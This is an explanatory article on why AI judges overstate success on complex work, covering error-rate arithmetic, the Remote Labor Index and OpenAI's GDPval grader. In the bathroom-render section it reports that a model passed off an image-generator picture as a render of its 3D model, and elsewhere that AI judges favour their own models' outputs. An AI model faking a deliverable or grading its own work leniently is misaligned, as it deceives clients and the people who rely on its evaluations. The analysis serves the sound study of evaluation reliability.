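# Why AI judges overstate success on complex work

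## What an AI judge is and how its errors change a success rate

An AI judge is an AI model that grades work, usually from another AI model but sometimes from a person. Adding up the judge's verdicts over many tasks gives the graded model's score, such as the share of exam questions it got right or the share of paid projects it finished to a client's standard. The usual name for this practice is "LLM-as-a-judge". LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

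Evaluators use AI judges mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed about 200 hours of human labour to grade five models' comments on 366 short student programs. A judge can also explain its verdict, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists as a second advantage. Often there is also no cheaper method. A few lines of code can check a multiple-choice answer, but they can't assess the quality of an engineering drawing or a market report.

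AI judges make mistakes, and those mistakes may not cancel out. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the AI judge gave two new models success rates on freelance projects that were two to three times those from human graders. Arithmetic explains how an error that large can arise and why the same judge can understate success on other work.

### The forms of judging

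In the simplest setup, the judge reads the task and the work and answers pass or fail. The success rate is then the share of work that the judge passes.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that splits that one decision into many. The judge marks each criterion, such as whether the report cites its data or whether the part fits the stated dimensions, and the marks add up to a score. Turning these scores into a success rate still requires a cut-off, the lowest score that counts as a success.

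Alternatively, the judge compares two pieces of work on the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. This yields a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. Zheng and colleagues noted that this method scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring each piece of work separately avoids this problem, but the scores can miss small differences and may shift if the judge model changes.

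Any of these judges can be given a reference, such as a correct solution, which can greatly reduce its errors. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, a pair of answers to each of ten maths questions, in both orders. GPT-4 judged a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when given them separately. It failed in 6 trials when prompted to solve the problem before grading, and in 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written independently.

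Some judges also have tools that let them open files, run code and look things up. A judge without tools works from whatever text or images the evaluator supplies and, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), cannot gather missing evidence before its verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the move to judges with tools to work that had become too specialised and had too many steps to judge in a single reading. But *Agent-as-a-Judge* compared five of these judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains where the task was to match people's preferences.

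### The 2023 result, and why it does not carry over

Much of the early confidence in AI judges came from one experiment. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part chat questions, and collected answers from six models. They then had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. In the abstract, they reported "over 80% agreement", the same level as between humans.

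The result has held up on the same benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on it, including leading models from early 2026, and found agreement of 79% to 85%, excluding ties. Models improved greatly in three years but agreement barely changed, which suggests that the benchmark had little room left to show improvement.

But choosing the better of two chat answers is different from deciding whether to accept a deliverable, the finished product that a client or employer asked for. One of two useless reports can still be better than the other, and a judge that reliably picks it might still accept both. Many of the 2023 comparisons were also easy, because the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a small model without chat training. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

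Judges differ far more when they assess correctness instead of preference. On JudgeBench, a set of items with objectively right answers, Norman and colleagues measured agreement from 65% for the weakest judge to 96% for the strongest. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on the chat benchmark by their main measure, but twentieth on JudgeBench. Even the best judges' high scores were on short items that contained everything needed for a verdict. A CAD model, by contrast, may have a fault in geometry that no picture of it shows.

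An AI judge's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models against human annotations in 20 datasets. On graded scores, every model tracked non-experts better than experts. Agreement was also higher on text written by people than on text generated by machines. Both findings are a problem for anyone who wants an AI judge to replace an engineer checking a model's output. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely on surface features that models also pick up.

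Length alone explains judges' errors less well than one might expect. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets. On three of the datasets, accuracy generally fell as outputs grew longer, but on a creative-writing dataset some judges did better on longer pieces. The difficulty seems to depend more on what judging a whole document requires, such as specialist medical insight, than on its word count.

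### Two error rates and one formula

A judge that gives pass/fail verdicts can make two kinds of error, so we need two numbers to describe its accuracy. The true acceptance rate, *s*, is the share of acceptable work that it passes. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of unacceptable work that it passes. A perfect judge has *s* = 1 and *f* = 0. In statistics, *s* is called the judge's sensitivity and 1 − *f* its specificity.

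Let θ be the true success rate, the share of work that qualified people would accept. The judge passes a fraction *s* of that share, which contributes *s*·θ to the judged success rate. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is unacceptable, and the judge passes a fraction *f* of it, which contributes *f*·(1 − θ). The judged success rate *p* is the sum:

*p* = *s*·θ + *f*·(1 − θ)

A judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 passes 90% of acceptable work and 10% of unacceptable work. If it grades 1,000 pieces and the true success rate is 5%, it passes 45 of the 50 acceptable pieces and 95 of the 950 unacceptable ones. That makes 140 passes, or a judged rate of 14%, which is almost three times the true rate. About two thirds of the work it passed is unacceptable. If the true rate is 70%, the judge passes 630 of the 700 acceptable pieces and 30 of the 300 unacceptable ones, so the judged rate is 66%, which is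 too low.

| True success rate | Acceptable work passed (share of all work) | Unacceptable work passed (share of all work) | Judged success rate | Judged ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | – |
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 18% | 8% | 26% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 63% | 3% | 66% | 0.94 |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% | 0.91 |

The judge is the same in every row. When success is rare, most of the work is bad, so the judge has many chances to pass bad work by mistake and few to reject good work. The reverse is true when success is common. A model that never succeeds still scores 10%, because the judge passes that share of bad work, *f*. The judged rate cannot fall below *f* unless the judge is more likely to pass bad work than good.

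Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the error changes sign. The judged rate exceeds the true one by *f*·(1 − θ) − (1 − *s*)·θ, and this is zero at

θ* = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*)

The judge overstates success when the true rate is below θ* and understates it when the true rate is above θ*. θ* is 50% for the judge in the table. If *f* rises to 0.3 while *s* stays at 0.9, as in the example Lee and colleagues plot, θ* rises to 75%, so a lenient judge overstates success over most of the range. Anyone who has measured *s* and *f* can correct a judged score by solving the formula for θ.

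Real judges can be much more lenient than that. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs, and humans also judged the feedback from six of the models. Most of the AI judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their *f* was above 0.75. This leniency would be hard to notice from overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. With *s* = 0.96 and *f* = 0.75, the formula turns a true rate of 92.5% into a judged rate of 94.4%, which is a small error, but it turns a true rate of 5% into a judged rate of 76%.

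That last figure is an extrapolation. Jain and colleagues studied one kind of task, and they call it a strong assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same across the models it grades. Some judges can also understate success. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback and passed 83.8% of the valid feedback. By the formula, a judge with those rates understates any true rate above about 74%. For one model whose true rate was 92.8%, estimates ran from 75.2% to 97.6%, so the largest error was an understatement.

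### High agreement can hide a large overstatement

Evaluators usually cite a judge's agreement rate, the share of work on which it and a person give the same verdict, as evidence that the judge is reliable. In every row of the table, the judge's agreement rate is exactly 90%, but its score can be nearly three times too high, exactly right, or slightly too low.

Wrong passes and wrong rejections both lower the agreement rate, but they offset each other in the success rate. When the true success rate is 50%, the judge makes 50 errors of each kind per 1,000 pieces, and the measured success rate is correct. When the true rate is 5%, it makes 95 wrong passes and 5 wrong rejections, so the measured rate is 14%. The judge disagrees with people on 10% of pieces in both cases. At a true rate of 5%, even a useless judge that rejected everything would agree with people 95% of the time.

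Statisticians therefore prefer measures that correct for chance agreement. Cohen's κ is (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*), where *A* is the observed agreement rate and *C* is the rate expected by chance, given how often each of the two graders gives a "pass". For the judge in the table, κ is 0.80 at a true rate of 50% and 0.43 at 5%. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges of Norman and colleagues had κ values between 0.38 and 0.51. With two equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70, so part of the drop probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 0.83 with experts across 13 studies, and cites a case with raw agreement of 0.80 but a κ of 0.59.

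Even a high κ doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used trivia questions with known answers, which left so little room for dispute that human graders agreed with their own majority 98.5% of the time. Judges with over 90% agreement could still give scores that differed from the human score by more than 10 points. Even the judges that did best on a chance-corrected measure were off by up to 5. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that when systems were compared on rating-scale data, judges with "almost perfect" agreement still led to many false findings of a difference. The risk of such findings was normal only when agreement was above 0.99.

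### The right order at the wrong level

A judge may get the level of success wrong and still rank models correctly. The formula rearranges to *p* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)·θ, a straight line that rises with θ as long as the judge passes good work more often than bad. If *s* and *f* are the same for every model, a better model always gets a higher score. With the judge in the table, models that truly succeed 5% and 10% of the time score 14% and 18%, so the second model's score is less than a third higher even though it succeeds twice as often.

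Thakur and colleagues found that even a crude text search can rank models well. The search marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer, and it put nine models in almost exactly the same order as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 means identical order). But its individual verdicts were far less reliable than those of the best AI judges. Because models tend to score academic work higher than experts do, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) uses their scores only to rank proposals. A judge can also be too harsh and still rank well. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), the judge ordered summaries of psychiatric records by number of errors much as a human annotator did (correlation 0.77), but counted 4.3 more errors per summary on average.

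All this assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every model's work, which may not be true. Suppose *s* is 0.9 for two models, but the judge passes 15% of the first model's failures, because they look more polished, and 5% of the second's. If the first model truly succeeds 5% of the time and the second 10%, their judged success rates are about 19% and 13.5%, so the worse model scores higher.

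*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) found that an AI judge and a human rater both rated AI-refined code above raw decompiler output, but the gap in the judge's ratings was 2.8 times as large. In a pass/fail test, fixed error rates would shrink a gap, not widen it. The comparison is loose because the study used ratings on a scale, with one human rater and 20 pairs, but nearly all the disagreement between the judge and the rater was about the raw output.

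AI judges sometimes also rank models in the wrong order. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared AI tools on real clinical questions. AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about which model was best, but not about how the others ranked. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists' (−0.20, compared with 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8). Lee and colleagues also found that uncorrected AI verdicts could change the order of models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers.

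## Freelance projects: an AI judge scored new models two to three times too high

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark whose tasks are projects that freelancers have done for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit, built it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. People grade every deliverable. In 2026 the Center also ran an AI judge on some of the same work, so the judge's success rates can be compared directly with the true ones.

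### The projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects from 23 categories of freelance work, including architecture, video animation, audio production, game development, data analysis and CAD (computer-aided design, drawing parts and buildings as exact digital models). Each project has a client's brief, the input files and a deliverable made by a professional. In one, the only input is a recorded voiceover, and the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. In another, the client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of the same ring with a marquise-cut stone.

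Most of the projects are past work that freelancers sold to the researchers for $15 to $200 each. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, collected 550 projects from them, and discarded those that were incomplete or unsuitable. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The mean was higher, at 28.9 hours, because a few projects took over 100. The work had originally cost a median of $200 per project and almost $144,000 in total.

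Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that is hard to grade. For example, they excluded search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear. They excluded back-end programming because graders could not easily assess it in a web browser, and they dropped projects in proprietary file formats that their grading software could not display. The AI judge of 2026 therefore assessed projects that were relatively easy to grade.

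### How people grade the work

Three people grade each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. Each grader reads the brief, looks through the input files, compares the AI's deliverable with the professional's, and judges whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job. The grader then chooses one of three marks and justifies it in writing: worse than the professional's work and not acceptable, as good as the professional's and acceptable, or better. The last two count as success.

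Mazeika and colleagues asked graders to spend at most 20 minutes on each deliverable, and they took 11.4 minutes on average. At that pace, grading one model's 240 deliverables three times takes about 137 hours. To remove wrong passes, the researchers then audited every deliverable the graders had marked as successful, so the audit could lower a model's score but not raise it.

The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Nearly all the work was bad, so even two graders who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time. When graders compared two AI deliverables and said which was better or whether they were equal, they gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. They chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

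From the 94.4%, we can also roughly estimate how often the three graders split. If it is the share of pairs of graders who agreed, 5.6% of pairs disagreed. A split vote among three people produces two disagreeing pairs out of three, so about 8.4% of deliverables had a split vote. Each split includes at least one vote to accept, so the average grader accepted at least 2.8% of the work. Because the six agents' published success rates averaged under 2%, a single human grader would, on average, have scored them higher than the full procedure did. "True" success in this benchmark therefore depends on the majority vote and the audit as well as on the graders' skill.

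### Why the 2025 paper rejected automated grading

Before settling on overall verdicts, Mazeika and colleagues tried writing a rubric for each project. They found that a deliverable could satisfy its rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, where it is hard to write down everything a client expects. Overall verdicts worked better. They also saved time, because a grader could go straight to a serious fault without marking every other item.

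Mazeika and colleagues ruled out AI judges because they considered grading these projects beyond the automated systems of October 2025. A grader may have to learn something about the trade, operate unfamiliar software, and examine pictures, sound and 3D models at length. Their results gave this view some support. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and on 0.8% when it operated programs by mouse and keyboard. The difference was only two projects, but it suggests that being able to operate ordinary software did not yet help.

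They also predicted that human graders would agree less often as AI deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. Human grading would therefore become more expensive as models improved, while the number of models to grade also grew.

### How the 2026 judge worked

As costs rose, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge after all. The judge was an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) running on one of the strongest models available. For each project, it opened the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. This closely follows the human procedure. Many AI judges lack the two advantages this one had, a professional's deliverable as a reference and the ability to open the actual files.

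The researchers then set a single threshold for how strict the judge would be across all projects and models. They chose it so that the judge's pass rate on work from four earlier models matched the 3.3% of deliverables that people had accepted. Those models were Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Butterfly Effect's agent Manus 1.6 Max.

Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the individual scores. Opus 4.6 scored 4.17%, Opus 4.5 3.75%, Manus 1.6 Max 2.92% and GPT-5.2 2.50% in the better of its two runs. These percentages correspond to 10, 9, 7 and 6 successes, each out of 240, so 32 of the 960 deliverables in the calibration set were acceptable.

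Tuning the judge to match the human pass rate fixed how many deliverables it passed, but not which ones. It could have matched the rate by accepting the 32 good deliverables, 32 bad ones, or any mix of good and bad that added up to 32.

The researchers next applied the judge, with the same threshold, to two models it had not graded before. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, 2.9 times the 6.25% that people had accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times the 8.33% that people had accepted. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar ratios, roughly 3 for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 for Opus 4.8.

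### The implied false acceptance rates

Converting the percentages to counts shows how the judge's errors changed. The counts are out of all 240 projects. The 2025 paper and the leaderboard both describe scoring on a private set of 230, but the published percentages give whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240.

People accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and rejected 225, while the judge passed 43. At most 15 of those 43 were good, so the judge wrongly passed at least 28 of the 225 bad ones, or 12.4%. For Opus 4.8, people accepted 20 and the judge passed 45, so at least 25 of the 220 bad deliverables passed, or 11.4%. These percentages are minimums for the false acceptance rate *f*, because each good deliverable the judge rejected would mean one more wrong pass.

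*f* must have been much lower on the calibration set. The judge passed about 3% of the 960 deliverables, or roughly 30, so even if all of those passes were wrong, *f* was only about 3%.

| Work graded | Deliverables | Accepted by people | Passed by the AI judge | Possible range of *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 960 | 32 | about 30 | 0% to about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 240 | 15 | 43 | 12.4% to 19.1% |
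| Opus 4.8 | 240 | 20 | 45 | 11.4% to 20.5% |

The judge was thus more than three times as likely to pass a bad deliverable from a new model as one from an earlier model. Chance does not plausibly explain this difference. If *f* were 3%, the judge would have wrongly passed about 7 of GPT-5.5's 225 bad deliverables, but it passed at least 28.

A judge with constant error rates would have scored both new models too low. The researchers had made the judged and true rates match on the earlier models, which set θ*, the true rate above which a judge understates success, to about 3.3%. Both new models had higher true rates than that. Suppose, for example, that the judge had passed half of the good work and 1.7% of the bad work. It would have scored the earlier models correctly at 3.3%, but it would have given GPT-5.5 a score of 4.7%, below the true rate of 6.25% and far below the 17.9% that the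 actual judge gave it.

Tuning the threshold had removed the overstatement that rare successes usually cause, but only for the earlier models. The judge overstated the new models' success because its error rates were different on their work.

A client who relied on this judge would have received mostly bad work. People had rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables that the judge passed, and at least 25 of the 45 from Opus 4.8.

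### The faked bathroom render

One project shows what a judge has to notice. The client supplied a scanned cadastral plan (an official drawing of the property), site photos and measurements. They asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and photorealistic renders of the redesigned bathroom.

To make a render, a designer builds a 3D model of the room to its measured size and chooses materials and lighting, and software then computes a picture of the room from a given point. Because the model is to scale, a proper render shows whether the fittings go into the space and whether the design is attractive. If the client wants the basin moved, the designer moves it in the model and renders the room again.

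GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model consisted of malformed blocks with no surface textures. According to the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, which draws a plausible scene without calculating it from a 3D model. The picture could therefore look convincing even if the bathroom it showed would not fit in the client's room.

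A judge would miss the fake if it only looked at the picture, which shows a photorealistic bathroom as the brief required, or only checked that the files included a render and a 3D model. To catch it, the judge has to open the 3D file in suitable software and see from the geometry that the model could not have produced the picture.

Banning generated images would not solve the problem. Scale Labs gave earlier agents an image generator as a standard tool, and some of the successes in the 2025 paper were generated advertisements and logos. A client who orders a logo is buying the image itself, but the bathroom client was paying for a picture of a specific design, so the same tool produced a fake.

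The bathroom project shows how an AI judge can wrongly pass work, but it is not a confirmed case because the Center does not report what its judge decided.

### Grading as a computer-use task

The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's failure to the difficulty of grading. A grader has to open each project in the right professional application, use it competently and judge the result as a client would. According to the Center, agents in mid-2026 were worst at operating software in this way, so the judge had the same weaknesses as the models it was grading.

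The judge's trouble with software explains why it made mistakes, but not why it made so many more of them on new models. It was just as bad at using software when it graded the earlier models' work, so something about the deliverables must have changed.

The early failures were often easy to see, and a judge needed little skill with professional software to reject them. Mazeika and colleagues sorted about 400 evaluations from the first round and found corrupted or empty files in 17.6% of the deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. One agent supplied 8 seconds of video when the client wanted 8 minutes. Others drew childlike pictures out of basic shapes.

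Newer models fail in less obvious ways. Fable 5, an Anthropic model the Center tested alongside the other two, designed a much better engagement ring than its predecessors. But on closer inspection, the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center judged the design unprofessional. A threshold that separates empty files from finished work may not separate a nearly professional ring from a professional one. Subtle faults like these also tend to raise false acceptance in other kinds of work.

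The Center's view of computer use may also be out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, reports that the model scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a computer-use benchmark. A judge built on such a model might open and inspect 3D files far more reliably than the one the Center tested. But the models being graded have also improved, so their failures look more convincing.

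### A critic had already checked the new models' work

The new models also worked under different conditions, which may have made their failures harder for an AI judge to detect. The Center for AI Safety's new set-up uses a "worker-critic loop". One agent does the project, then a separate critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker revises the deliverable, and the cycle repeats until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center added the loop because agents tend to overrate their own work, and reports that it improved the results.

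The earlier models probably had no such critic. The Center calls the loop an addition, and Scale Labs' description of the older set-up includes a standard prompt, media tools and a budget of $30 per project, but no critic step. However, Manus and the version of Opus 4.6 on the leaderboard ran in their makers' own software, which may have included some form of checking.

If the difference is real, it offers another explanation for the rise in *f*. The critic and the judge did almost the same job in almost the same way. The worker could repair any fault the critic noticed, but the faults it missed stayed in the final deliverable, and a similar judge would probably miss them too. The bad work that reached the judge would then contain an unusually large share of faults that AI graders miss.

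The Center did not test this inference. The loop was introduced along with stronger models, larger budgets ($50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5), up to 24 hours of working time and more than 30 professional applications. Any of these could have made failures look more polished. To isolate the critic's effect, people and the judge could both grade the new models' first drafts as well as their final versions. If the judge's *f* was much lower on the first drafts, the loop was partly responsible.

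This problem affects the human scores less, because they measure whether people would accept the work. Revisions that satisfy the critic but not a client don't raise those scores. Where the critic's complaints were justified, the revisions raised the true success rate, and the human scores reflected that improvement.

### How firm the result is

The overstatement is too large to be explained by the small sample, but its exact size is uncertain. Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for its success rates. The standard Wilson formula gives 95% intervals of about 4% to 10% for GPT-5.5's human-graded rate and 14% to 23% for its AI-judged rate. For Opus 4.8, the intervals are about 5% to 12% and 14% to 24%. The two intervals don't overlap for either model. But if people had accepted one more GPT-5.5 deliverable, the ratio of its AI-judged rate to its human-graded rate would have been 2.7, and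 with one fewer it would have been 3.1.

Mistakes by the human graders could explain part of the gap. To explain all of it for GPT-5.5, the graders would have had to reject, by majority vote, at least 28 deliverables that a reasonable client would accept, nearly twice as many as they accepted. The published agreement rate doesn't rule this out, because it dates from 2025, when the work was worse and easier to reject. Still, a fault like the one in the bathroom project supports the human verdict, because anyone can confirm it by opening the file.

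The experiment covers one judge, one threshold and two new models. The Center published totals for each model but not by type of work, so the errors may be concentrated in 3D and CAD projects or spread evenly. A judge with a separate threshold for each category might do better, although 32 acceptable deliverables across 23 categories would be very few to tune it on.

The judge was better at ranking the models than at scoring them. Its order had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human order, and the Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress. That correlation also depends on few projects, since neighbours in the human ranking of the four earlier models were only one or two successes apart. The judge put Opus 4.8 two projects ahead of GPT-5.5, while people put it five ahead. The judge was clearly right that both new models were better than all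 four earlier ones.

Someone who used the judge only to follow the trend would have known that models were improving but greatly overestimated how fast. People accepted about twice as much work from GPT-5.5 as from the average earlier model, and 2.5 times as much from Opus 4.8, but the judge's pass rate rose about sixfold for both.

### Scores after July 2026

Fable 5 had the highest score in the Center for AI Safety's 2026 results. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter from early July, gives the score as 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元, explains that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the run. The score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects. The Center now gives 15.8%, which fits 38 successes out of 240.

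Mixing AI and human grades on one leaderboard can rank models in the wrong order. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, which is more than people gave Fable 5. A leaderboard that combined those two scores would put GPT-5.5 first, even though people accepted about two and a half times as many deliverables from Fable 5 as from GPT-5.5.

Models have improved considerably since then. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model's product page lists a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index at high effort, a setting that lets the model do more work on each task.

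| Model | Success rate | Projects out of 240 | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | People |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | People |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | People |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | People |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | People |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Not stated with the score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Not stated with the score |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Not stated with the score |
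| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Not stated with the score |

Anthropic does not say on the product page who graded these four runs or how, and refers readers to the model's system card (a technical report on its testing) for the methods. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, as the earlier scores do, so they probably cover the full set. Scale Labs runs the human grading for the benchmark and evaluates models on request, so Anthropic could have obtained the scores that way.

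Fable 5.1's score of 17.9% probably didn't come from a grader as lenient as the Center's judge. If it had, and the judge had made the same errors as it did on GPT-5.5, the model's true rate would be about 6%, far below the 15.8% that people gave its predecessor, Fable 5. A fall of that size is unlikely, even allowing for differences in how the two models were run. If people or a much stricter AI judge had graded the work, we would expect a score slightly above Fable 5's, as this one is.

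The gain would still be large even if the judge were as lenient as the Center's. With an *f* of 12.4% and no wrong rejections, a judged rate of 41.3% corresponds to a true rate of about 33%, twice that of Fable 5. The Remote Labor Index depends on someone's judgement of a deliverable, and its reputation for strictness comes from the human graders. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), however, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts the index with benchmarks on which a judge evaluates the deliverable, and treats the score as proof that the model can do tasks that were previously impossible.

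The research group Epoch AI separately tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This is compatible with Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3% on freelance projects, which still means failing 141 of the 240, because the index counts each project separately, while an employer needs work that is consistently good enough across a whole job.

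## Office documents: how often an AI grader agrees with professionals

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals compare office work by AI with work by people in their own occupation, then trained an AI grader to make the same comparisons. This grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. The Center for AI Safety cites the five-point gap as matching its own experience with freelance projects. But the Center found that its judge scored new models too high, and an agreement rate doesn't show whether a grader scores too high or too low.

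### The tasks and the human grading

GDPval is a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Each has a request, usually some reference files, and a professional's deliverable. The files include spreadsheets, slide decks, PDFs, audio, video and some CAD designs.

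A professional from the relevant occupation read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more deliverables without being told who had made them. Style sometimes revealed the maker. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's model Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI collected three deliverables per task from each model and had three people grade each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours of professional time per model.

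Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models that OpenAI tested for the paper. Human graders judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI offers the automated grader as a cheaper option for outside researchers but does not consider it "a full substitute for industry expert graders".

A model's work can lose such a comparison and still be acceptable to a client. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's and showed them to other experts. About 29% of the new ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", roughly 48% were acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and 23% were better than it. GDPval's win rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model succeeds, and this would be true even if an AI judge agreed with the professionals perfectly.

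### What the automated grader cannot see

OpenAI built the grader on GPT-5, set to a high level of reasoning, and trained it to compare deliverables as the professionals do. It runs in an isolated computing environment with no internet access and no programming language except Python, so OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable. Three are software tasks that need other languages, and others require the internet, for instance to find and download music. The grader also transcribes speech poorly and struggles with sounds other than voices. The 66% figure leaves out all 12 tasks and any run in which the grader hit a system error, so it describes the work that the grader could handle best.

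The container lacks some of the fonts that professionals used, so some of their documents look different to the grader than they would on an ordinary office computer. If missing fonts spoil professionals' layouts more often than models', the grader will favour the models. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens or whether it changes any verdicts.

The grader agreed less with professionals when it judged the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers, as GPT-5.5 did when it judged clinical answers. Part of the drop occurs because strong models' work is harder to tell from a professional's, and professionals also agree less with each other about it. But the gap between the grader and the professionals was smaller for other companies' models, so something specific to OpenAI's models probably contributed.

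Self-preference could explain why the grader agreed with professionals less often on OpenAI's models. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI gave its models the same software packages as the grader. A file that looked right when the model checked it would probably look right to the grader too, even if it displayed badly on a professional's computer. Either cause would raise the scores of OpenAI's models, but a grader that was too hard on them could equally produce a lower agreement rate.

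### What the five-point gap measures

The agreement rate in GDPval gives partial credit. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if it prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. If *H* is a person's verdict and *A* is the AI grader's, their agreement on that deliverable is

1 − |*H* − *A*|

Two verdicts score 1 if they match, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if only one is a tie. The average score was 65.7% between the AI grader and people, and 70.8% between two people.

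A grader who picked winners by coin toss would score 50% on this measure, and one who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The AI grader scored 15.7 points above 50% and a second professional scored 20.8 points above it, so the AI grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the professional's.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the AI grader agreed with people most often on the least capable models, and that people also agreed with each other most often on those models. Agreement is easy to reach when a model rarely wins. GPT-4o beat the professional only 12.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose the professional's deliverable would match people in close to 87% of comparisons if ties were rare.

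None of these figures shows whether the AI grader's win rates are too high. Suppose professionals prefer a model's deliverable in 40 of 100 comparisons, with no ties, and the AI grader disagrees with them in 34. The win rate then depends on how the 34 disagreements divide:

| AI grader wrongly prefers the model | AI grader wrongly prefers the professional | Agreement rate | Win rate from the AI grader |
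|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0 | 66% | 74% |
| 17 | 17 | 66% | 40% |
| 0 | 34 | 66% | 6% |

With GDPval's formula, the AI grader's average verdict can be too high or too low by up to 100% minus the agreement rate, or about 34 points here. Narrowing that range would require comparing each model's win rate under the AI grader with its win rate under human graders, but OpenAI's appendix covers agreement rates instead.

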